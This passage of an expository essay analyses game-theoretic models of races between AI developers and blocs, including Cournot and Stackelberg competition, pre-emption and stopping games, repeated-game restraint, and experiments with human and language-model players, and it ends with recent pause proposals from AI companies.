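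Emery and colleagues model another way the losers' systems can matter, by letting the chance of disaster depend on a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases. This is because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and because each team relies on the other's precautions instead of taking its own. Polborn's players can't rely on each other in this way, because one player's caution doesn't offset another's recklessness.

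In the running example the blocs' hazards add, so each new bloc increases the total danger. Without spillovers, each bloc still runs for 40 years however many others there are, and the chance of survival falls from 45 percent with two blocs to 14 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more competitors usually mean more danger, but for a different reason. Here the danger rises because more AI is running, even though no bloc becomes more reckless when another joins.

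## Games in which one developer moves first

In Cournot's model, each firm chooses its output without seeing its rivals' choices. AI developers often act in turn. One developer signs for a data centre or releases a model, and its rivals then decide how to respond. When this happens, the order and timing of their moves may matter more than whether they compete on quantity or price.

### A leader in the water market

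The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg added a leader to Cournot's market in 1934. The leader picks its output, the follower sees it, and the follower then picks its own. If firm 1 leads, it knows that firm 2 will sell (90 − q₁)/2 units. Each extra unit from firm 1 therefore makes firm 2 sell half a unit less, and the price falls by 0.50 instead of 1. Firm 1's profit becomes

q₁(90 − q₁)/2,

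which peaks at 45 units. Firm 2 sells 22.5, so total output rises from 60 to 67.5 and the price drops from 40 to 32.5. The leader earns 1,012.50, up from 900, and the follower earns 506.25. If each unit also does 45 of damage to bystanders, the extra output lowers society's net benefit from 900 to about 759.

Once firm 2 has settled on 22.5 units, however, firm 1 would rather cut back to 33.75. A follower that expects this cut will sell more than 22.5, and both firms' output moves back towards 30 units each. Moving first therefore helps only if the follower sees the leader's choice before making its own, and if the leader would lose by reversing that choice, which makes the commitment credible.

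Building capacity makes a commitment partly credible. Suppose again that a unit costs 10 to build and nothing to run, and that firm 1 builds first. Firm 1 can then run its units for free, while firm 2 still has to pay 10 for each unit it adds. Firm 1 will run about 36.7 units and firm 2 about 26.7. Firm 1 would leave part of any larger plant idle, and firm 2 can work that out. Firm 1 earns about 978, so building first gives it roughly 70 percent of the extra profit it would get from a perfect commitment.

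AI developers can meet the second condition more easily for data centres than for runtime. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell how long a developer runs a powerful system inside it. If the follower has to guess the leader's choice, the developers are back in a Cournot game, regardless of who acted first.

### A leader in the runtime game

In the two-bloc game, suppose that half the benefit of each year's use reaches the other bloc (s = 0.5). The follower runs for 40 − 0.5T₁ years, so the leader can keep it from running at all by committing to 80 years. Each year the leader adds makes the follower cut back by half a year, so total runtime grows by only half a year. The added year raises the leader's utility by 0.1 directly and the follower's cutback lowers it by 0.025, for a gain of 0.075 before counting the added danger. Even at 80 years, when the leader's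 utility is 14, this gain exceeds the 0.07 loss from half a year of danger. Beyond 80 years, the follower has no runtime left to cut, so each further year adds a full year of danger and the leader stops.

If each bloc's use harms the other (s = −0.5), the follower runs for 40 + 0.5T₁ years. The leader now gains by running for less time, because the follower gives up half a year for every year the leader gives up. The leader runs for 13 years and the follower for 47.

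| Spillover (s) | Total if blocs choose together (years) | Leader runs | Follower runs | Total with a leader | Chance of survival: together → with a leader | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 59% → 45% | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 45% → 45% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| −0.5 | 160 | 13 | 47 | 60 | 20% → 55% | 2.7 | 5.5 |

Leadership thus raises the danger when the follower's response slopes downward and lowers it when the response slopes upward. At s = 0 the response is flat and the order of moves makes no difference. This pattern depends on the leader wanting its rival to run less, which it does in this game whenever s is below 1.

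A downward slope can also come from a hazard that rises with total use. In the earlier version of this case, two blocs with no spillovers each ran for about 24 years and had a 75 percent chance of surviving. If one can commit first, it runs for about 62 years, the other runs for about 2, and the chance of survival falls to 60 percent.

At s = −0.5, both blocs do better when one moves first than when they choose simultaneously and get 2.0 each, but the follower gains far more than the leader. Each bloc would therefore prefer to follow, and both may wait for the other to move.

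At s = 0.5 the leader promises to run for a long time, but it may stop sooner than promised, because it would do best to stop at 40 years if the follower had dismantled its programme for good. At s = −0.5 the leader promises to stop after 13 years, but it would want to run for 63 once the follower had settled on 47. Data centres already paid for make the promise to run for a long time more believable and the promise to stop early less believable. To make restraint believable, a bloc would have to leave the data centres unbuilt or give someone else control of the off switch.

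### Choosing when to deploy

Stackelberg's model fixes in advance who leads. In a pre-emption game, each player chooses when to move, and fear of moving second can make both move too early.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it first and decide later. A safe system earns 1 in each period if it is the only one on the market. An unsafe system does harm in the period it is released, its owner pays liability, and it then leaves the market. Firms that deploy at the same time split the profits or the liability. A firm that deploys first with a safe system keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

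Suppose that each system has a 52 percent chance of being unsafe, that the liability equals one period's profit and that testing catches every unsafe system. Deploying early then loses 0.04 on average and teaches the firms nothing that testing would not. If the correlation between the two systems' risks is 0.5 and the first mover keeps 70 percent of the market, the model gives each firm these payoffs:

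| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Firm deploys early | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Both firms deploy early, although both would earn more by waiting. If the first mover keeps only 60 percent, a firm no longer gains by deploying early while its rival waits, but it still loses by waiting while its rival deploys early. There are then two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both deploy early. Choi and colleagues attribute the second to a "fear of missing out". At 55 percent, each firm waits whatever its rival does.

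The race is more likely when developers build on similar technology, because their systems' risks are then correlated. The first mover's advantage over its rival matters only if both systems prove safe and the firms go on to compete. The chance of that is 23 percent if the risks are independent and 36 percent at a correlation of 0.5.

Similarity can also lead firms to wait too long for their own good. If the two systems are identical, each firm can learn whether its own system is safe from the other's release. Suppose there is a 62 percent chance that both systems are unsafe, tests catch 70 percent of unsafe systems, and the first mover's share is 60 percent. Each firm would earn 0.07 if both deployed early and 0.03 if both waited. But a firm whose rival deploys early can earn 0.15 by waiting for the result, and a firm that deploys early alone loses 0.01, so both firms wait.

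Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", meaning less entry than would maximize the firms' joint profit. When an unsafe system would do very great harm to other people, society is better off if both firms wait, unless the later period counts for much more than the first. Their model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage. A laboratory could learn from a rival's chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but not from a release that killed everyone.

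To counter the race to deploy early, they suggest raising liability in line with the expected harm and reducing the first mover's advantage, for instance through public support for open models. They doubt that governments can reduce this advantage enough, so they also see a case for regulating risky releases directly.

### Why a shared loss can cancel

Liability discourages early deployment in that model because only a player that deploys has to pay it, whereas a shared catastrophe also harms the player that waited. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* bases its main result on this difference.

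Let V be the value of AGI to the player that deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it, D each player's loss in a catastrophe and p the chance that the AGI is safe. If the winner takes everything, the first to deploy expects pV − (1 − p)D − I. The other player expects −(1 − p)D, since it wins nothing and suffers the same catastrophe. The advantage of being first is

[pV − (1 − p)D − I] − [−(1 − p)D] = pV − I.

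The size of the loss D does not affect the choice between deploying and letting the rival deploy, because it lowers both expected payoffs equally. With V = 25, I = 10, D = 100 and p = 0.8, the expected payoff is −10 from deploying and −20 from letting the rival deploy. If D rises to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −190 and −200, and the player still prefers to deploy by a margin of 10.

The developer deploys whenever V is above I/p, or 12.5. But deploying is better for it than a world in which nobody builds AGI only if V is above (I + (1 − p)D)/p, or 37.5. The paper calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A larger D raises only the upper threshold, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. A planner who counted both players' losses would not deploy until V reached 62.5.

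According to the paper, nuclear deterrence lacks this feature because a state that does not strike keeps the peace. Its payoff from waiting is about zero, so the choice between striking and waiting still depends on D, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

### When waiting makes AGI safer

The cancellation depends on comparing two players on the same date. In the paper's model, safety research raises p over time, but the comparison uses the value of p when someone deploys. It therefore shows who would rather deploy then, but does not cover the possibility that nobody deploys until later.

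A small extension, which is not in the paper, allows for that. Suppose that if one player holds back, the rival deploys at once with probability r. Otherwise both spend another year on safety research, p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and each has an even chance of being first. The advantage of deploying now is

10 − (1 − r)(6.25 + 0.1D).

Here 10 is the advantage of being first today, 6.25 is the player's expected gain from next year's prize, and 0.1D is the expected loss that a year of research would avert. The loss cancels only when r = 1. With D = 100, deploying now is better only if the rival has more than a 38 percent chance of deploying at once. With D = 1,000, that chance must exceed 91 percent. A worse catastrophe therefore deters deployment unless the player is nearly certain that its rival will deploy anyway.

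The players' expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If each thinks the other is about to deploy, both deploy, and if each thinks the other will wait, both wait. The cancellation shows that a race can sustain itself, but not that a race is the only equilibrium. The paper treats the rival's acceleration as the default because it studies a race already under way, which amounts to assuming that r is close to 1.

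That assumption matters for the paper's prediction that a "warning shot", meaning a disaster that falls short of extinction, would not slow the race by itself, since it would only raise the players' estimates of D. In the extended example, raising the estimate from 100 to 1,000 would stop any player that put the chance of its rival deploying immediately at between 38 and 91 percent. The prediction holds for players that put that chance above 91 percent.

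Monitoring could lower r. The paper accepts that a leader would return to weighing costs and benefits if it could verify that its rival was far from able to deploy. But near the end of the race, a laggard could learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and so release an unsafe system first.

A player that fears a catastrophe has a reason to deploy first if it believes its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts those chances at 80 and 70 percent, being first is worth an extra 0.1D to it. With D = 100 that is 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if AGI brought it no profit. The paper calls this term the "saviour premium". Two laboratories that each consider themselves the more careful one would both have this incentive, and it would be stronger the more they feared a catastrophe.

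The paper proposes imposing liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. Liability doesn't cancel because only the player that deploys would bear it, while sharing the prize reduces the advantage of being first. In the example with p = 0.8 and D = 100, the lower threshold would rise to the planner's 62.5 with either a liability of 200 that falls only on a player whose AGI proves unsafe or a rule giving the loser 40 percent of the prize. Since nobody could pay after an existential catastrophe, the paper proposes that developers post the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. It acknowledges that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and it presents smaller sums as a partial deterrent.

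### Laggards that gamble

So far, the players in these pre-emption games have been equally capable. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state that has fallen behind will deploy a technology it barely understands. In their model, two states gain knowledge at random over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. Winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −e, where e is again enmity. A disaster is worth −1 to both states.

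A simplified case shows what tempts the laggard. Suppose that it is sure to lose if it waits. An attempt to deploy ends the race with probability a, either in victory or in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is d. If the attempt fizzles, the laggard loses anyway. It does better to gamble when

e × a > d.

With an 11 percent risk of disaster and a 50 percent chance of ending the race, the laggard gambles if enmity is above 0.22. If weaker technology lowers that chance to 15 percent, enmity has to exceed 0.73. A laggard therefore takes the risk only if it is strongly hostile and its technology is reasonably effective. Stafford and colleagues find the same combination in their full model, where the laggard might also catch up.

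Catching up can make such a laggard safer, because it could then build the same weapon with more knowledge to spare. In one of the draft's illustrations, this cuts the risk of each attempt from 11 percent to 1 percent. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a narrower gap always reduced safety. The results differ because Armstrong's follower never has to act once the leader has deterred it, whereas this laggard may still win with an inferior technology. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard waits, and closing the gap makes the race more dangerous in this model too.

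If a laggard may gamble, the leader also has a reason to take risks, because winning quickly ends the chance that the laggard will cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues still advise against a general policy of widening or narrowing gaps between great powers, and think reducing hostility between them may be more effective.

Safety research can backfire in the model. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they hold back while one is behind and use the weaker version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race, and only a much larger cut would make the race safer. These figures are for the safest equilibrium at each level of risk, so they apply only if the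 states coordinate on caution whenever caution can last.

In the leader-follower version of Currie's race model, the follower sees how much the leader spends on capability and safety before deciding whether to compete. Either kind of spending can deter the follower, because more capability makes the leader more expensive to overtake and more safety makes losing easier to accept.

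## Repeated games and decisions about when to stop

The follower in Currie's model sees one decision and responds once. AI developers release models every few months, watch one another's releases and change their plans, so a developer that speeds up this year can expect a response next year. That prospect may hold it back even without a contract or a regulator. A one-shot game leaves out future responses, which may be the main reason rivals ever show restraint.

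### Restraint between patient rivals

In the water market, each firm would earn 1,012.50 if both sold 22.5 units, but either could earn about 1,139 by selling 33.75 while the other still sold 22.5. Suppose the firms compete every period and both follow a rule that economists call a grim trigger: sell 22.5 as long as the other does, and after any breach sell the Cournot quantity of 30 forever. A firm that breaches the rule gains about 127 once, then loses 112.50 in every later period because its profit falls from 1,012.50 to 900.

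Let β be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping to the rule is worth 1,012.5/(1 − β), while breaking it is worth 1,139 + 900β/(1 − β). Restraint pays when

β ≥ (1,139 − 1,012.5) / (1,139 − 900) ≈ 0.53,

or exactly 9/17 without rounding. With n firms the threshold is (n + 1)² / [(n + 1)² + 4n], which gives 0.57 for three firms and 0.74 for nine. A larger group therefore needs more patience, since each member's share of the joint profit is smaller and the gain from a breach is larger relative to it.

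A period in this model is the time rivals need to notice a breach and respond. If next year's profit is worth 95 percent of this year's, two firms can sustain restraint as long as each would respond within about 12 years.

A fixed chance of catastrophe, h, in each period makes cooperation harder. The firms earn next period's profit only if they survive, so β(1 − h) replaces β. If h is 5 percent, β must be at least 0.56 for restraint to hold. If β is 0.95, restraint fails only when h exceeds 44 percent. The same substitution works for the chance that one developer wins outright and the rivalry ends. But if everyone knows which period will be the last, restraint fails from the start. Nobody can punish a breach in the last period, so both firms breach then. They therefore have no future cooperation to lose by breaching in the period before, so they breach then too, and so on back to the first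 period.

### When punishment endangers the punisher

A fixed h assumes that firms cannot change the danger. The conclusion reverses if overproduction creates the danger. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that both firms are destroyed in any period when they sell more than 45 units in total, and that all other periods are safe. A firm that commits a breach now risks destruction as well as losing future profits, so the threshold for β falls from 0.53 to 0.41.

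Punishing the breach also hurts the punisher more, however, because a firm that returns to Cournot output shares in the danger it creates, whereas in the ordinary market it loses only money. If its rival sells 30, the wronged firm could sell 15 instead of 30, which keeps the total at 45. It would earn 675 instead of 900, but nobody would face the 5 percent risk that period. When β is above 0.87, the wronged firm prefers to sell 15, so its threat to race forever is not credible.

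Firms that patient still hold back without the threat. Once β reaches 0.71, a firm selling 22.5 won't breach even if its rival would never respond, because a 5 percent chance of losing all future profit outweighs a gain of 127.

In the two-bloc runtime game, a threat to race in response is more credible, because a bloc whose rival runs for 40 years does better by running too than by abstaining.

### Stopping for good

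At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what makes coordination so hard.

In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger is a frontier hazard that depends only on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped. A firm that stops alone keeps earning from what it has built, but its rival's progress can still destroy it. Since the danger comes from development rather than use, the quantity in this model is technological progress, whereas Jones's T covers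 use.

One more step of progress raises all of a firm's future profit by some percentage but puts all of it at risk at the hazard rate. A monopolist stops when the percentage gain falls to the hazard rate. In every equilibrium, the frontier gets at least that far, and no further than the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it assumed the rival would stay where it is.

The argument for the ceiling works backwards from what a firm would do once its rival had stopped. At the ceiling, the profit from pulling ahead of a stopped rival no longer justifies the risk, so if one firm stops there, the other stops too. Each firm therefore knows that its rival would match its stop at once, and that continuing could earn it at most the profit from pulling ahead of a stopped rival, so neither goes further.

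A Cournot firm likewise treats its rival's quantity as fixed. In the running example, when each bloc's use harms the other (s = −0.5), a bloc that has run for as long as its rival stops when 0.1/(6 + 0.05T) equals the hazard of 0.01. This happens at 80 years, which is exactly the runtime in the Cournot equilibrium. The floor is 40 years, the runtime a single bloc would choose. The chance of surviving 80 years is 45 percent if only the frontier counts, but 20 percent if the two blocs' hazards add.

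The two models also use the assumption differently. Cournot's firms treat their rival's choice as fixed when they act, but no firm in *Racing to Ruin* believes this. There, the assumption only marks the furthest point that competition can reach when each firm sees the other stop.

Rivalry can create a large gap between the floor and the ceiling. In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology. If the firms always split the prize evenly, the two bounds coincide and the chance of catastrophe is 22 percent. If the share depends moderately on who is ahead, the chance is 44 percent at the floor and 78 percent at the ceiling, and the firms reach the ceiling in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute.

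### Where Cournot profits fit

These bounds rest on a condition called log-supermodularity: a rival's progress must not lower the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profit. At the stopping point, this is the same as requiring that the firm's reaction function not slope downward. Linear Cournot profits fail the condition if output is what the firms choose. In the water market, one more unit from firm 1 raises its profit by a proportion of roughly

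1/q₁ − 1/(90 − q₁ − q₂),

which shrinks as q₂ grows. The theorem therefore leaves out the original Cournot market, as well as the runtime game with spillovers between 0 and 1.

The model can still include a Cournot market if firms race over something else. The version that Fudenberg and Koh released on 31 July 2026 has an example in which firms choose output at every moment while their technology lowers their unit costs. A rival with lower costs reduces a firm's margin, so a given cost saving is a larger percentage gain, and the condition holds. Unit cost starts at 1, and buyers would pay at most 5. Competition adds little danger in this example. The firms stop when unit cost has fallen to between 0.60 and 0.56, with a 23 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

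A larger market makes these firms stop sooner, since a firm with a wide margin gains proportionally less from cutting its costs. If buyers would pay at most 9 instead of 5, neither firm would start. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the opposite: firms raced at a loss when the market was above a critical size. The firms in that model compete for a prize they don't yet have, while these firms already earn profits that a catastrophe would wipe out.

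The 17 August version keeps the same bounds but moves the Cournot example to an online appendix. It also describes the ceiling in terms of a frozen rival, rather than as the choice of a "representative firm" with mistaken beliefs, as in the July version. The main addition is a test for whether both firms stop together at the ceiling. They stop there in every equilibrium if doing so gives a higher payoff than stopping first at any earlier date, which tends to hold when a firm loses a lot by falling behind. The two blocs with s = −0.5 pass this test, so both would run for the full 80 years.

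### Late news and little trust

The analysis so far assumes that a firm knows immediately when its rival stops. If firms find out only after a delay, the one that stops first loses ground to its rival while the danger continues. Each firm would like both to stop but would rather stop second, a situation economists call a war of attrition.

To find out how much delay is too much, Fudenberg and Koh use an example in which a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, its rival's lowers it at rate b, and the hazard δ is constant and larger than a. Let r be the discount rate. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium when news of a stop arrives at a rate below

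ra / (δ − a + b).

With r at 0.1 a year, a at 0.5, b at 0.25 and δ at 1, this is one-fifteenth, which corresponds to an average delay of 15 years. A condition in the paper requires a higher discount rate, though the payoffs remain finite at this one. Such a long delay is tolerable only because the hazard is extreme, with a 63 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year of racing. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is 7 years. When news arrives quickly, firms may still overshoot the ceiling, but the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

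Doubts about the rival do more harm. Suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees, and puts the chance that the rival is rational at only 8 percent. In the example with a hazard of 1, the outcome then depends on the delay in an unexpected way:

| Average time to notice a stop | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Either stop together at once or race forever |
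| 0.6 to 2.3 years | Race forever |
| Less than 0.6 years | Stop with at least some probability |

Somewhat faster news about whether a rival has stopped makes matters worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for it. A firm that was going to stop on an agreed date can keep going briefly to check that its rival has stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. News has to travel very fast before a firm gains by stopping first and counting on a rational rival to follow.

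The firms also need much more trust in each other to avoid racing when the hazard is lower and the danger is therefore less obvious. With an average delay of two years and a hazard of 1, they are certain to race if each thinks its rival is less than 9 percent likely to be rational. At a hazard of 0.6, that threshold rises to 38 percent.

### Pausing and resuming

The stops in *Racing to Ruin* are more final than most decisions about AI development. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated 24 September 2026, the same two economists, Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, let firms change speed whenever they like. A safety line, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, advances at a constant speed below the firms' top speed. There is danger only while the more advanced firm is ahead of the line. Firms that stay exactly on it, which the paper calls pacing,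 face no risk.

Whether they do so depends on the hazard above the line. Suppose that firms discount at 10 percent a year, that developing at top speed raises a firm's own profit by 6 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 3 percent, and that safety advances at half the top speed. A firm that slows down alone to the speed of safety gives up 3 percentage points of profit growth. If its rival slows down too, it gets half of that back, so a joint slowdown costs each firm only 1.5 points. For a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's results give three regions:

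| Hazard above the safety line | Permanent pacing from a tie on the line | Racing at all times |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5% a year | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| 1.5% to 3% | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 3% | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and the safety line. In the lowest region, a firm can secure the payoff from racing by racing, whatever its rival does, and that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing. In the highest region, a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and both prefer the equilibrium with pacing. A grim trigger can also sustain pacing there, because each firm would actually carry out the threat to race.

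More danger therefore favours restraint in this model, because pacing firms can avoid the hazard. In the water market, by contrast, a fixed h undermined restraint. Faster safety research also helps. If safety advanced at three-quarters of the top speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.75 and 1.5 percent.

Pacing is harder to achieve once firms are far ahead of safety. With a hazard of 2 percent in the same example, two tied firms would pause to let safety catch up only if that took less than about 21 months. If it took longer, the growth they gave up and the danger during the pause would outweigh the benefit, and they would keep racing.

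In the model, pacing also depends on how soon firms see each other's progress. If they see it only when AI models are deployed, the longest lag that still allows pacing in the example is about 10 months at a hazard of 1.6 percent, 4.6 years at 2 percent and 12 years at 2.5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside companies could shorten the lag. This would help most near the lower cutoff, where the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

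But firms can also cooperate in taking risks. In the paper's model, when a firm's profit from its own development grows faster than discounting and danger erode it, the firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the safety line than by pacing. Each accepts the other's risky turn in return for its own. Since the firms count only their profits, they may prefer this arrangement even though outsiders would be safer under pacing.

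### A race of many rounds

The grim trigger works because continued cooperation is worth more than the gain from one breach. A large prize at the end of a race can change that. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in each of which developers choose between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe work is faster and avoids the cost of precautions, but it risks a setback that wipes out the developer's earnings. That risk grows with the share of rounds the developer spends on unsafe work.

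Some developers in the model are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others start safe and then copy their rival's last move, a milder form of punishment than the grim trigger. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate whoever earns more, rather than assuming that developers calculate an equilibrium.

When the final prize dwarfs what developers earn along the way, the outcome depends on the setback risk of a developer that is always unsafe, p, and the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work, v. Two unsafe developers finish v times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − p. Both would do better by being safe if v(1 − p) is below 1, so if

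p > 1 − 1/v.

Imitation favours safety only if p > 1 − 1/(3v). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, which totals three times the half-prize that a safe developer wins against a safe rival.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Developers are unsafe below 33 percent, and better off for it, and they are safe above 78 percent. In between, unsafe behaviour spreads even though they would all gain from safety. In a short race, copying a rival's last move doesn't shift these thresholds, because an unsafe rival that gets ahead in the first round stays ahead and wins the prize. In a long race, where the earnings in each round matter more than the prize, the safe and copying strategies take over at a setback risk of 60 percent.

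In the main model, the setback affects only the developer that took the risk, although Han and colleagues report that the results for short races also hold when the racers share the setback. Their measure of welfare averages only the developers' payoffs, so "better off" at a risk below 33 percent does not cover anyone outside the race.

### Experiments with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of this race. In each round, each player chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. If both played safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both played unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. After each round from the fifth on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending. The player in front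 at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

The winner, but not the loser, could then lose everything if it had made unsafe moves. The probability of this loss was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The experimenters had preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Players acted unsafely no less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

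An exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants also found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their rival had just done so. In the fullest model, the odds were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival. Players who had started with an unsafe move tended to make more of them later. People seem to respond to each other's moves, as the repeated-game argument requires.

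The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the title suggests. In the fullest model, being a step further ahead made an unsafe move less likely after both players had chosen the safe one, but this effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version that left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, so a player further ahead was if anything more likely to make another unsafe move.

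The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one makes a single unsafe move, it finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even with the maximum risk set at 90 percent, its chance of a setback is only 10 percent, and its expected score is about 99. A player can win with very little unsafe play as long as its rival does less, so this race is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' contest than to Cournot's market.

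### Experiments with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models and added races with three to five players. Before interpreting any choices, they used 41 questions about the game's rules, positions and payoffs to test whether the models understood it. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or relabeling the two moves, could change its later choices even though the game was the same.

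Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could also respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to being behind. Adding players had no consistent effect, and the design makes any effect hard to isolate because the payoff per round also changes with the number of players. When everyone plays safe, each player earns 1 point a round in a two-player game but loses 0.2 in a five-player game. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models, prompts and settings they tested, so the simulated players can't yet substitute for human players, let alone companies.

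Experiments with human players can show whether people respond to one another's moves under known rules and payoffs, but they are a much weaker guide to how often laboratories would cut corners on safety. A laboratory's decisions involve boards, investors and safety staff over several years, and nobody can tell it the maximum risk in advance. Neither experiment includes a catastrophe that harms both sides. A loser who had been unsafe in every round kept all its points, so the only reason to fear a rival's unsafe moves was the chance of losing the prize. Testing Fudenberg and Koh's account of restraint would require a game in which one player's unsafe moves could wipe out both players' earnings and each player could see whether the other had slowed down.

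## The assumptions that separate the models, tested on laboratories and blocs

Unlike the players in the race experiments, who all knew the rules, nobody in the AI industry knows which rules apply. The models so far imply different answers to three practical questions.

| Model | Another developer joins | One developer slows alone | Developers observe each other better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot, with some shared benefits | Total use and danger rise, though each developer runs less | Rivals expand and replace part of the cut | Little change, unless someone can now commit first |
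| Price competition without capacity limits | No change if two identical sellers already compete | Rivals serve the customers it loses | Little change in a single round |
| Contest for a prize | Usually more danger, but less in Polborn's model | Rivals ease off or speed up, depending on the prize | Safer if the gap proves wide, often more dangerous if it proves narrow |
| One developer moves first | Total use usually rises | Followers expand if responses slope down and cut back if they slope up | Commitments become visible, which raises danger if responses slope down |
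| Repeated or stopping game | Restraint requires more patience | Rivals follow if they see the slowdown and trust it to last | Restraint usually becomes easier |

Most of these differences come from four assumptions: what developers choose, how rivals respond to restraint, whose systems create the danger, and whether developers can see and reverse one another's choices.

### Amount, price, speed or date

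AI companies have proposed slowing down by delaying development or by capping capability. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested on 30 November that Congress consider making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far a superintelligent system may surpass humans. Neither proposal restricts how long developers run finished models or what they charge for them.

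A fixed pause also restrains developers more as development speeds up. If each generation of models takes six months to build, a 90-day wait cuts the pace by at most a third. If AI research assistants shorten that to two months, the same wait could cut it by 60 percent.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next flagship model from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. If Anthropic used the spare chips to serve customers, it would be slowing development and increasing runtime at once. That choice would be restraint in a stopping game but expansion in a Cournot model of deployment.

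Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how a six-week delay could change the odds during a takeoff. At the racing pace, if all three laboratories delayed that long, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 72 percent. If only one delayed and its rivals did not respond, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 74 percent, and that laboratory's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to 31 percent.

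### Whether rivals expand or follow

In the statement Pacing the Frontier (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure would exist even if rivals didn't speed up in response, because a developer that slows loses ground to a rival that keeps its pace.

Gan's model can produce either response. When one laboratory slows, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, so a further improvement in its chances is a smaller share of what it has at stake. But with three or more laboratories, a head start also adds more to the chances of one that has moved closer to even odds. Near equal speeds, rivals slow down on balance if

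Π/B > N(N − 2),

where Π is the prize, B is what each laboratory has at stake whether or not it wins, and N is the number of laboratories. The threshold is 0 with two laboratories, 3 with three and 15 with five. Gan's main case has three laboratories and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small cut by one of them draws no response at all. A larger cut draws a weak one. If one laboratory reduces its research from 50 to 10 percent of its computing, the others reduce theirs to 46 percent.

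Safety practices may spread between companies more easily than slowdowns do. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down about it, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence also encourages others to race. Rivals could therefore copy a developer's safeguards and still match its speed.

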